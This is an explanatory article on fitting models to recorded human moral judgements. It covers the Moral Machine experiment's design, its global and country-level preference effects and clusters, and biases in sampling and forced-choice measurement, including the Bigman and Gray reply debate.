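# Learning human moral judgements from data: the Moral Machine, court rulings and the biases that carry over

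## How a machine learns a moral judgement from recorded ones

Researchers in machine ethics try to make computer systems behave in morally acceptable ways. One approach is to collect moral judgements that people have already made, fit a statistical model to them, and use the model to predict how people would judge a new case. The best-known collection comes from the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Other collections consist of survey answers, short verdicts on everyday conduct, or court rulings.

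### From ten people to an eleventh

Suppose a car's brakes fail and it will hit one of two groups of people. Ten people choose which group to spare in two different cases. When the choice is between two adults and one adult, eight spare the two. When it is between a child and an adult, seven spare the child. A model can use these answers to predict whether an eleventh person would spare one child or two adults, a choice none of the ten faced.

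Someone first has to choose the cases, and the choice limits what the model can learn. If no question contains a jaywalker, the model cannot learn how people treat jaywalkers. Each case must then be described by its features, the properties that the model takes into account. The features here are the number of people and the number of children, so a doctor or a pregnant woman would count as one adult. The ten people's answers are the labels, the recorded human judgements that the model learns to predict. Both questions are forced choices, with two outcomes and no way to abstain or treat them alike. Even a person who finds the second question unanswerable has to pick an outcome, which is then recorded as a label.

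Next comes the fitting. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used a simple rule for Moral Machine answers. Every feature has a weight. The value of an outcome is the sum of the weights of the people it spares, and the probability that someone picks it depends only on U, its value minus the value of the alternative:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U}}$$

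When the two values are equal, P is one half. Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, which can be done by hand for two questions. The 8–2 split gives odds of 4 to 1, so one extra life has a weight of ln 4, about 1.39. The 7–3 split gives being a child an additional weight of ln(7/3), about 0.85. In the new case, the child's side gains 0.85 for the child and loses 1.39 for having one person fewer, so U is −0.54 and P is about 0.37. The model therefore gives a 63% probability that the eleventh person will spare the two adults.

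Preference learning means fitting a model to choices between options so that it can predict or make further choices. Full-sized models work in much the same way, with more features. Kim and colleagues reduced the website's characters and road conditions to 18 features, fitted their model to each respondent's first eight answers and tested it on the other five. When the model treated each respondent as unrelated to the rest, adding respondents did not improve its accuracy. When it assumed that respondents belonged to a group with shared leanings, accuracy rose as the sample grew from 4 people to 128. This gives some support for guessing an eleventh person's choices from those of ten others. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) applies the same kind of simple rule to about 15 million dilemmas, then checks it against a more flexible machine learning model to find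 what the rule misses.

The rule assumes that weights add up, so a plain sum of "child" and "legal" cannot represent someone who gives children priority only when they cross the road legally. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) lists this kind of mismatch among the obstacles to modelling moral preferences. Another is that people's first few answers can be unstable and may not match their later choices.

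The car can do only one thing, so a prediction of 63% still has to be turned into a decision. This requires combining many people's judgements into one, a step called aggregation. The example pooled all twenty answers, two from each person, before fitting, so one pair of weights stood for everybody. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes a more explicit procedure: ask each person to compare a few dozen pairs, fit a model per person, merge those models into a summary, and apply a voting rule to whatever options the car faces. Whether such a vote has moral authority is a separate question. If the car follows the likelier answer, it spares the two adults every time it meets this case, and the 37% predicted to choose otherwise have no influence on what it does.

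### Rules written by hand

The older alternative is to write the rules down. A programmer might tell the car to spare the larger group and, if the groups are equal, to spare whoever is crossing legally. Anyone can read such a rule, argue with it, and trace a bad decision back to it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, distinguish this "top-down" approach from "bottom-up" learning and favour a hybrid.

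Deciding which moral rules to program is difficult because philosophers don't agree on a theory. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, questioned 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology (morality as duties and constraints), 31% towards consequentialism (morality as producing the best outcomes) and 37% towards virtue ethics (morality as good character). Respondents could endorse more than one, and 34% gave some other answer.

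Agreement on ethical principles would not be enough, because, as *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) points out, even known principles would lack the formal specification a machine needs. Maximising good outcomes is the easiest principle to formalise, but it can justify taking a healthy patient's organs to save five others, which most people think immoral, as Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues note in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Noothigattu and colleagues regard the lack of a formal specification as arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions, and they use people's opinions in its place.

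Even when a model learns moral judgements from data, people still have to choose its features by hand. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether it matters, when two patients need the same kidney, that one of them has made a large donation to medical research. Someone has to decide before training whether the model will have that information. A learned weight is also awkward to offer as a reason for a decision. If a self-driving car hits someone, "seven people in ten chose this" explains the model's output, but the victim's family may want more of a justification.

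### The trolley problem

Many of the recorded dilemmas descend from a 1967 thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track, where five men are working, onto another, where there is one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the puzzle the trolley problem, and in the usual version a bystander can throw a switch. In a companion case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Both cases weigh one death against five, yet judgements reverse. In the PhilPapers results, 63% of philosophers would switch and 13% would not, while 22% would push and 56% would not. The problem is to find a principle that accounts for the difference. One candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which permits a harm that a person foresees as a side effect but forbids the same harm as a means. A model whose only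 feature is the number of deaths must treat the two cases alike, so it will mispredict at least one of them. The Moral Machine's makers also put classic trolley cases to the public, and *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, includes responses to them from 19,720 volunteers. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that using such cases to check whether a machine decides well misunderstands the purpose of the thought experiments. The objection has force because Foot's cases test principles against judgements, and a tally of answers does not identify the principle.

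### What each kind of record contains

Simulated dilemmas record which of two outcomes a person picks in a situation where a researcher controls every detail and nobody bears the consequences. The label omits much of the person's thinking. Kim and colleagues found that people took longer over the dilemmas for which their model's predictions were least certain, which suggests that people found those choices difficult, but the label is the same whether a person agonised for a minute or answered in two seconds.

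Surveys and crowdsourced verdicts record approval or disapproval of an act described in words. For *Morality is Contextual* (2025), researchers wrote 300 scenarios in which someone breaks a moral rule, and participants answered "Blame", "Support" or "Neutral". The neutral option let them avoid taking a side, which a forced choice does not allow. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues compiled 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations to train a model called Delphi. For instance, helping a friend is judged good, and helping a friend spread fake news is judged bad. These judgements cover far more of life than dilemmas about runaway cars, but a phrase of a few words leaves each reader to imagine the circumstances.

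Court rulings differ from both because they come from real cases and have consequences. A ruling records what a court decided under the law in force, on the evidence before it, in a dispute that someone took to court and did not settle. It may differ from what the judge thought morally right.

### Predicting a judgement and justifying it

Everything so far concerns predicting what people judge. If seven people in ten would spare the child, it does not follow that a car ought to, unless a further premise connects what people judge to what is right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, illustrate the problem with this argument: few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical. The inference fails because the premise contains nothing about ethics. They see no fallacy in using a model of Moral Machine answers to summarise preferences,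 only in drawing moral conclusions from it. Collecting more records will not solve the problem. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, observes that a recorded choice looks the same whether it came from deep conviction, a whim, conformity or a misreading of the question.

Predicting human moral judgements and making coherent ones can require different models, because people answer the same dilemma differently when its wording changes. Conitzer and colleagues note that a system meant to predict human judgements has to reproduce this inconsistency, whereas one meant to judge coherently might have to avoid it.

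### Three biases, and why size does not cure them

A model can also make poor predictions, or learn to predict the wrong thing, because of its data. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) divides the vague term "biased data" into separate problems, three of which recur wherever people's judgements are used as labels.

Sampling bias, also called representation bias, arises when the people who answered differ from those the system will affect. If the ten people in the example were all students, their answers might be a poor guide to the views of pensioners who live along the car's route. Measurement bias arises when the question or record captures something other than the intended judgement. For example, a person who would rather toss a coin but has to pick a side may be recorded as favouring children. Historical bias is prejudice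 in the judgements themselves, which an accurate model reproduces. If the people of some country value a minority's lives less, a car trained on a perfect survey of them will do the same.

Collecting more answers reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for asking people whose views differ from those of the people affected. One group of ten people might split six to four by chance and another group differently, and this random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Suppose that 70% of a website's visitors would spare the child, but only 50% of the people the car will affect would. With n answers from visitors, the random error is typically the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / n, while the gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups does not depend on n.

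| Answers | Random error (points) | Gap between visitors and those affected (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 20 | 24.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 20 | 20.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 20 | 20.0 |

Conitzer and colleagues hope that a system built on many people's views might be morally better than any one person, because idiosyncratic mistakes cancel out. Combining views doesn't remove a mistake that most respondents share, however, because mistakes cancel out only when they point in different directions.

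Vaccination surveys offer a rare chance to see this with real numbers, because official counts exist to check them against. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 dose by 17 percentage points. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 was off by 4.2. They split the error of any such survey into three factors:

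$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

N is the size of the population, n the number of answers, and σ the spread of opinion in the population. The important term is ρ, the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero. If one person in a thousand answers a yes-or-no question on which the population splits evenly, the square root is about 32 and σ is 0.5, so a ρ of just 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points. Recruiting more people of the same kind does not help, because ρ then rises along with n. Bradley and colleagues calculate that, at its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people.

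Sampling bias disappears if everyone affected answers, since n then equals N. The other two biases remain, because everyone would be answering the same forced choice and any prejudice would show up at its true strength. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with two engineers. One has a smile detector that fails more often on women, and it improves when she adds photographs of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on scores from human assessors, and it underrates women. He also collects many more records of women, but the model does not change, because the new records carry the same assessors' scores.

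## The Moral Machine: forty million choices and how they differ by country

The Moral Machine grew out of a series of surveys on whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its own passengers. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) questioned six groups of Americans recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. In the first group, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

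In a later survey, participants imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want others to ride in cars that minimise deaths but have a selfish reason to choose a protective one. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 to 21 if the government required every car to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law might therefore increase deaths. If self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers, the deaths from delaying their adoption could outnumber the lives saved in rare dilemmas.

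Researchers called for a public discussion of the rules autonomous cars should follow. Their own surveys had covered one country and varied a few details at a time. The Moral Machine, which *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) describes as a continuation of this research, opened the questions to anyone with an internet connection.

### Thirteen dilemmas at a time

The website went online in June 2016, at first in English and later in ten languages. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed the 39.61 million decisions the site had collected by December 2017 from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

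A visitor to the Moral Machine website sees two pictures of a car whose brakes have failed. The car stays on course in one and swerves in the other, and skulls mark the characters who are certain to die in each. The visitor must click on the outcome they find preferable. They can press a button to read a written description, but they don't need it to answer.

The dilemmas vary nine attributes. Six concern the characters: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. Each session has 13 dilemmas, two for each of these six attributes and one generated entirely at random. The other three attributes vary across all the dilemmas: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether that group is inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

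The site draws on 20 characters, and each side has between one and five of them. There are men and women of several kinds (elderly, large, athletic, executives, doctors), a boy and a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The number of possible dilemmas grows quickly. For gender, there are seven matched pairs, such as a male and a female doctor, and the site picks from one to five pairs, with repeats allowed. That gives 791 combinations. Awad and colleagues count the other attributes in similar ways:

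| Attribute | Combinations of characters |
|---|---|
| Number of characters | 1,168,629 |
| Humans or pets | 193,038 |
| Social status | 58,547 |
| Gender | 791 |
| Age | 461 |
| Fitness | 461 |
| Total | 1,421,927 |

The background attributes multiply the total by 18, because there are two possibilities for swerving, three for who is in the car or on the road, and three for the crossing signals. This gives 25,594,686 dilemmas, not counting the random ones.

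Even 40 million decisions are too few to cover every possible dilemma. The dilemmas about the number of characters have 21 million versions, but visitors made only about 6 million decisions on them, so most versions received no answer. The analysis therefore has to average across versions, because it can't estimate a separate preference for each.

### How the averaging works

Market researchers and political scientists use conjoint analysis to find out which features of an option influence people's choices. Respondents choose between options that differ in several features at once, such as candidates of different ages and educations. The researcher varies the features at random, so they can study any feature on its own by comparing the options that have it with those that do not, because the other features balance out.

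The quantity that Awad and colleagues estimate is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the change in the probability that respondents spare a group when one attribute of the group changes, averaged over all the other attributes. For age,

$$\text{AMCE} = P(\text{spare the younger}) - P(\text{spare the older}) = 0.49$$

Every decision in an age dilemma spares either the young or the old, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Since they differ by 0.49, respondents spare the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%. The effect of 0.49 is this gap of 49 percentage points, not the share of people who favour the young.

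The researchers turned each decision into two records, one for each group, and marked whether the respondent spared that group. A simple regression on these records gives the difference between the two averages. Passengers cannot jaywalk, so the researchers estimated the effect of crossing legally only from dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. The site also showed scenes without crossing signals more often than scenes with them, so the researchers adjusted the weights to compensate.

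An AMCE depends on the design of the questions as well as on the respondents. In the age dilemmas, everyone on one side was younger than their counterpart on the other, but the pairs could be a child and an adult, an adult and an elderly person, or a child and an elderly person. The figure of 0.49 combines all three. If half of the dilemmas had instead matched people of the same age, age could not have affected the choices in that half, and the overall effect would have dropped to about 0.245 even though respondents' preferences were the same. Awad and colleagues left a small set of such like-for-like dilemmas out of their main results for this reason.

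Averages can also hide how attributes combine. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* breaks some of the same data down further. In one set of dilemmas between young and old female characters, respondents spared the young 84% of the time when there was no crossing signal, but only 66% when the young were crossing illegally. A single effect for age averages over these differences and over differences between respondents. An average of 74.5% could come from respondents who each vary in their choices, or from a large majority who always spare the young and a minority who never do.

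### The nine global effects

Awad and colleagues published the effects in a bar chart, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) give them as numbers in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. The last two columns below convert each effect into shares the same way as for age.

| Preference | AMCE | Chose it | Chose the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% | 21% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% | 24.5% |
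| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| Legal crossing over illegal | 0.35 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% | 42% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% | 44% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% | 45% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% | 47% |

Awad and colleagues see the three largest effects as possible building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as matters policymakers must consider. The preference for the young is the contentious one, since Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving forbid choosing between victims by age. The preference for larger groups is easier to defend, though a quarter of decisions went against it. In these dilemmas, the larger group had the same characters as the smaller one plus one to four more. Some respondents may have sacrificed the larger group because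 it was jaywalking or because the extra character was a dog.

The effect of social status is harder to accept. It comes from dilemmas about executives and homeless people, and it is as large as the effect of obeying the law. A model that reproduced these choices accurately would favour executives over homeless people about twice as often as the reverse, which is an example of historical bias. The preferences for fit people and for women raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Awad and colleagues say they do not endorse valuing some people above others or suggest that cars should discriminate on any of these grounds.

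The "global" results pool everyone who visited, so countries with many visitors, such as the United States, Russia and Germany, influence them more than others. Giving every country the same weight would make Luxembourg count as much as India, and weighting by population would let a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues consider each option defensible and open to criticism.

### Single characters

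Awad and colleagues also used the random dilemmas with a single character on one side to measure how the chance of survival changed when that character was someone other than an ordinary adult. A girl was 15 percentage points more likely to survive than an adult man or woman, and a cat was 16 points less likely. The baby in the stroller was the most likely to survive, followed by the girl, the boy, the pregnant woman and then doctors. Near the bottom, in descending order, were the homeless person, the elderly man, the elderly woman, the dog, the criminal (spared slightly less often than the dog) and the cat.

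The girl's advantage of 0.15 is smaller than the effect of 0.49 for age, but the two measure different things. Her advantage is over an adult, whereas many of the age dilemmas set a child or an adult against an elderly person. In the random dilemmas she might also face five other people, and their number would often matter more than her age.

### Differences between respondents

After a session, visitors could fill in a survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues used 492,921 completed surveys to test whether these six characteristics predicted people's choices, and concluded that none had a sizeable influence. They then compared contrasting groups on each characteristic, such as people with incomes below $10,000 and above $80,000. All nine preferences kept the same direction in every group. For example, men and women both tended to spare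 women, but the tendency was stronger among women.

The size of these differences is uncertain because the reported units may be wrong. The published article reports that men were 0.06% less inclined than women to spare female characters, and that people one standard deviation more religious were 0.09% more inclined to spare humans over pets. The accepted manuscript by Awad and colleagues gives the figure for men in percentage points. But the regression predicts a choice coded as 0 or 1, so a coefficient of 0.06 would normally mean six percentage points. If so, men would have spared female characters about 54% of the time and women about 60%. Both groups would still have favoured female characters, but the gap would be substantial for a preference this weak.

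Differences between groups are small, but individuals can still disagree about whom to spare, even when they share the same age, sex and politics. One decision in four favoured the old over the young, and knowing respondents' income or religion does little to predict who made those decisions.

### Three clusters of countries

Differences between countries were larger. The researchers used the internet address of each respondent's device to work out their location, and kept the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. These had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. The researchers calculated the nine effects separately for each country, then looked for countries with similar sets of nine effects.

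The raw numbers are not directly comparable. The preference for humans over pets ranges from roughly 0.3 to 0.7 between countries, while the preference for staying on course is below about 0.1 everywhere, so the preference for humans would dominate any measure of similarity. To prevent this, Awad and colleagues standardised each effect:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here x is a country's effect, μ the average over all countries and σ the standard deviation. A z of −1 means the country's preference is one standard deviation weaker than average. All nine attributes now count equally, including those on which countries barely differ in absolute terms.

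The distance between two countries is the ordinary straight-line distance between their lists, extended to nine dimensions. Ward's method then builds the clusters from the bottom up. It starts with 130 groups of one country each and repeatedly merges two groups, always choosing the merger that adds least to the spread within groups. Merging groups A and B adds

$$\Delta = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B} \, \lVert \bar{z}_A - \bar{z}_B \rVert^2$$

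where n is the number of countries in a group and z̄ its average list. The process ends with a single group, and the record of mergers forms a tree. Cutting the tree near the top gives a few broad clusters, and cutting it lower gives many narrow ones.

Awad and colleagues cut it into three:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, with the Scandinavian countries and the Commonwealth countries each forming a smaller group inside it.
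- The Eastern cluster contains East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, and also France and a number of territories with French influence.

Respondents in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status than those elsewhere, while respondents in the Southern cluster had a much stronger one. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference than the others for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Western respondents were more inclined than the others to let the car stay on course. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for sparing people crossing legally were similar in all three clusters.

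The cluster names describe their members only roughly. When Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine groups, Brazil was grouped with Russia and Poland, Vietnam with Britain and the United States, and Hungary with France. They compared these groups with the nine regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries by their answers to surveys about values. Assigning each group to the region that most of its members come from puts only 59% of countries in the right region, though that is far more than any of 1,000 random groupings achieved.

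Language does not explain the clusters. They remained much the same when the researchers kept only the decisions made from the pictures alone, and Spain is not in the same cluster as most of Spanish-speaking Latin America. The choice of clustering method matters more, and the three clusters are a convenient summary of countries that vary along a continuous range. A different algorithm did better than Ward's method on one measure of how compact and well separated the clusters are, and a different merging rule did better on another measure when there were fewer than ten clusters.

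The smallest countries are also hard to place. If 101 people each complete one session, they answer about 202 dilemmas about age. The standard error of the age effect is then

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.745 \times 0.255}{202}} \approx 0.06$$

so the estimate could easily be off by 0.12 in either direction. For a country with 448,125 respondents, the same calculation gives less than 0.001.

### Strength and direction

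A z-score shows how a country compares with the average, so a low score does not necessarily mean the opposite preference. Scores on the project's public website are easy to misread in a similar way, because the site rescales each preference so that, of 117 countries, the one with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. On sparing more characters, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00.

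Japan's score of zero means that its preference for sparing more people was the weakest of the 130 countries, not that it had no preference. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) traces these scores to the country data that Awad and colleagues released, where Japan's effect is 0.374, so respondents there spared the larger group about 69% of the time. It also found that the effects for sparing more people, younger people and people of higher status were positive in all 130 countries.

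Women are a partial exception, since Awad and colleagues report a preference for sparing them in "nearly all" countries. A few reversals are unsurprising because the global effect is only 0.12 and its standard error in a country with 101 respondents is about 0.07, so a true preference for women could appear as a slight preference for men by chance. The effects for pedestrians and for staying on course are weaker still and come close to zero in some countries, while the large preferences vary between countries in strength but not in direction.

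The strength of each preference still matters, because preferences can conflict in real dilemmas. Suppose that in an imaginary country A, 80% of choices favour the young and 70% favour the larger group, while in an imaginary country B the figures are 70% and 80%. Both countries prefer to save the young and larger groups, but a car must choose between one child and two elderly people. Under the additive rule from the ten-person example, youth has a weight of 1.39 in country A and the extra person 0.85, which gives the child a 63% chance of being saved. In country B the weights are swapped and the child's chance is 37%. A car that followed the majority would therefore save the child in country A and the two elderly people in country B.

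### What goes with the differences

Awad and colleagues also tested whether the preferences vary with other differences between countries. They used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of countries on two measures. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Country measure | Moral Machine measure | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
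| Individualism | Sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing those crossing legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per person | Sparing those crossing legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Income inequality | Sparing higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from the United States in all nine preferences | 0.49 | 72 |

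Individualistic cultures emphasise the distinct value of each person, which Awad and colleagues link to wanting to save as many people as possible. Collectivistic cultures stress respect for older people, which fits their weaker preference for saving the young. The individualism index has weaknesses because it rests largely on surveys of IBM employees.

Respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, presumably because people there see rules broken more often and punished less. Worldwide, respondents spared pedestrians who were crossing legally 35 percentage points more often than jaywalkers. This gap was only about 3.4 points larger in a country one standard deviation higher on the World Bank's rule-of-law indicator.

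In countries with more unequal incomes, respondents showed a stronger preference for sparing executives over homeless people. The preference for sparing women was weakest where women's survival prospects were worst, as measured by life expectancy and the ratio of girls to boys at birth, which falls where parents abort female fetuses or kill newborn girls. These results are troubling for anyone who wants to train a car on local opinion, because in both cases the car would tend to add to an existing disadvantage.

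Cultural distance from the United States summarizes how differently people in a country and Americans answer the World Values Survey. The greater this distance, the more a country's Moral Machine choices tend to differ from American ones. This held after Awad and colleagues allowed for geographic distance, but the two distances together explained only 18% of the variation between countries. Because the measure compares each country only with the United States, two countries equally far from it may be very different from each other.

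The correlations suggest that the website captured real differences, since random clicking would be unlikely to correlate with inequality or the rule of law. But they cannot show how individuals reason. For example, individualistic countries have a stronger preference for saving more people, but the people who hold that preference may not be the more individualistic ones.

A correlation between countries can appear even when the country makes no difference to anyone's judgement. Suppose that rich respondents everywhere spare the executive 72% of the time and poor respondents 62%. If 80% of the website's visitors are rich in an unequal country and 40% are rich in a more equal one, the averages are 70% and 66%, even though rich and poor respondents each answer the same way in both countries. Awad and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that wealthier people are probably overrepresented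 in their sample, especially in unequal countries.

Causes are just as hard to identify, because wealth, individualism and the rule of law tend to occur together. Awad and colleagues found that their main results held when they controlled for several such factors, but they do not claim to know why countries differ. Countries are also not independent cases. Argentina and Uruguay share a language and much of their history, so finding the same pattern in both is weaker evidence than finding it in two unrelated countries, but a standard significance test counts them as two independent observations.

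## What the Moral Machine's questions and respondents leave out

The Moral Machine's respondents selected themselves by choosing to visit the website. The only evidence of who they were comes from an optional survey, which about one in five completed. Awad and colleagues report in their supplementary information that about 70% of these were men, and that most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

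Awad and colleagues consider this sample less biased than those in most psychology experiments. They also argue that it represents the tech-savvy people who are most interested in self-driving cars and most likely to use them. Such a sample would be better suited to forecasting sales than to deciding whom a car should hit, because the car can also kill people who would never buy one. Few respondents were elderly, and respondents sacrificed the older characters in about three out of four age dilemmas.

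### Reweighting the answers

When a sample contains too many young men, researchers can give each young man's answer less weight. This is post-stratification. The researchers divide the sample and the population into the same cells, such as women aged 25 to 34 with a degree, and give everyone in a cell the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{cell's share of the population}}{\text{cell's share of the sample}}$$

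Suppose men make up 70% of a sample but half of the population. Reweighting the sample to match the population gives each man's answer a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and each woman's a weight of 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. The Moral Machine's figures probably imply that men spare female characters 54% of the time and women 60%. At those rates, reweighting raises the average only from 55.8% to 57%, because men and women answer similarly.

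Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers of Americans who had completed the survey, using population shares from 15 million census records. They divided people into 300 groups by six age bands, two sexes, five income levels and five levels of education. They dropped the 20 groups that had no respondents, which made up less than 4% of the population. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. The five strongest effects hardly changed and kept their order.

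This is some reassurance about Americans, but it rests on what Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption, that within each cell, people who visited the website resemble people who did not. An unrecorded trait can make this assumption false. Suppose that half of a country's young male graduates enjoy moral puzzles, but 90% of those who visit the website do. If puzzle-lovers spare the young 80% of the time and the others 60%, the average for all young male graduates is 70%, but the website's figure is 78%. Post-stratification gives everyone in the cell the same weight, so the cell's average stays at 78%.

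Recording the trait would help only if someone also knew how common it was in the population. For example, the Moral Machine survey had four questions about attitudes to machine intelligence, but a census has no matching figures.

The researchers did not repeat the exercise for the other 129 countries. Comparisons between countries are therefore reliable only if the website attracted similar people everywhere, or if differences in who it attracted did not affect the results.

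### Adding a third answer

Even a representative sample would have faced forced choices. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can decline to rank the victims. They recruited American and British samples that roughly matched each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 people who passed their attention checks. Each question was about general policy and covered a single attribute. They randomly assigned 1,129 participants to choose between two options, such as programming cars to save women and kill men, or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

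When respondents had only two options, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was added as a third, 97.9% chose it. The forced choice turned what was at most a slight leaning into a large majority, which is a clear case of measurement bias. A model fitted to the two-option answers would give being a woman a weight of ln(0.877/0.123), about 1.96. An extra life had a weight of 1.39 in the ten-person example, so a car that used both weights would sacrifice two men to save one woman, even though almost everyone who had the third option chose equal treatment.

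The third option might have been popular because it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore asked 843 Americans the same questions with a new third option, under which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the attribute. For gender, 92.6% still chose the third option, as did 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. But when the attribute was obeying the law, 53.1% preferred to spare the law-abiding.

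In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other car's decisions also depended on people's age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes.

Bigman and Gray compare the Moral Machine with an imaginary version that forces people to choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean people want racist cars. They acknowledge that their own samples were much smaller and came from two Western countries.

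### The reply, and what each side can show

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of the third option. They argued that it could just as accurately have been to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse than treating their lives equally. They added that the more neutral wording in the second study had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

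Their second argument was that Moral Machine visitors were free to ignore an attribute. Someone who thought cars should ignore age could choose by another attribute, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have disappeared. The argument shows that many visitors did not ignore age, but a majority could still have done so. If 51% of visitors ignored age and so spared the young half the time, while 49% always spared them, the effect would be 0.49, which is the published figure.

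Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data that bear on the question more directly. After their 13 decisions, visitors could adjust nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, with equal treatment at the midpoint. More than 99% of those who saw the sliders moved at least one, which gave 585,531 sets of answers. The table compares the most common slider positions with the website's forced choices and with the most common answers in the first survey that had a third option.

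| Attribute | Forced choices on the website | Most common slider position | Most common answer in Bigman and Gray's first survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | 75.5% for more | Favours more | Save more |
| Age | 74.5% for younger | Favours younger | Equal |
| Legal crossing | 67.5% for legal | Favours legal | Equal |
| Social status | 67.5% for higher | Equal | Equal |
| Fitness | 58% for fit | Equal | Equal |
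| Gender | 56% for women | Equal | Equal |
| Pedestrians or passengers | 55% for pedestrians | Equal | Equal |
| Staying or swerving | 53% for staying | Equal | Equal |

Both sides' data support treating people equally regardless of status, fitness or gender. Awad and colleagues accept that the forced choices were misleading about status, and suggest that they revealed an implicit bias which respondents would not want a car to act on. In preference learning, a model trained only on the forced choices would learn the bias without the objection to it.

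The main disagreement is about age. About 80% of participants in Bigman and Gray's first survey wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, but the slider answers clearly favoured the young. Neither result is decisive. The slider users were the same self-selected visitors, and they had just made 13 forced choices. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on those choices, and many people may have left it near that point. The preference for the young also held among people who had moved the age slider, but they too saw the estimate first. Bigman and Gray had more representative samples, but their result depends partly on wording.

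Randomly assigning members of one representative sample to the different formats would show how much the format affects people's answers, but it might not show which answer reflects their real preferences. Awad and colleagues suggest that people's preferences about these cars may be inconsistent and still unsettled, and that each method may draw out a different part of them.

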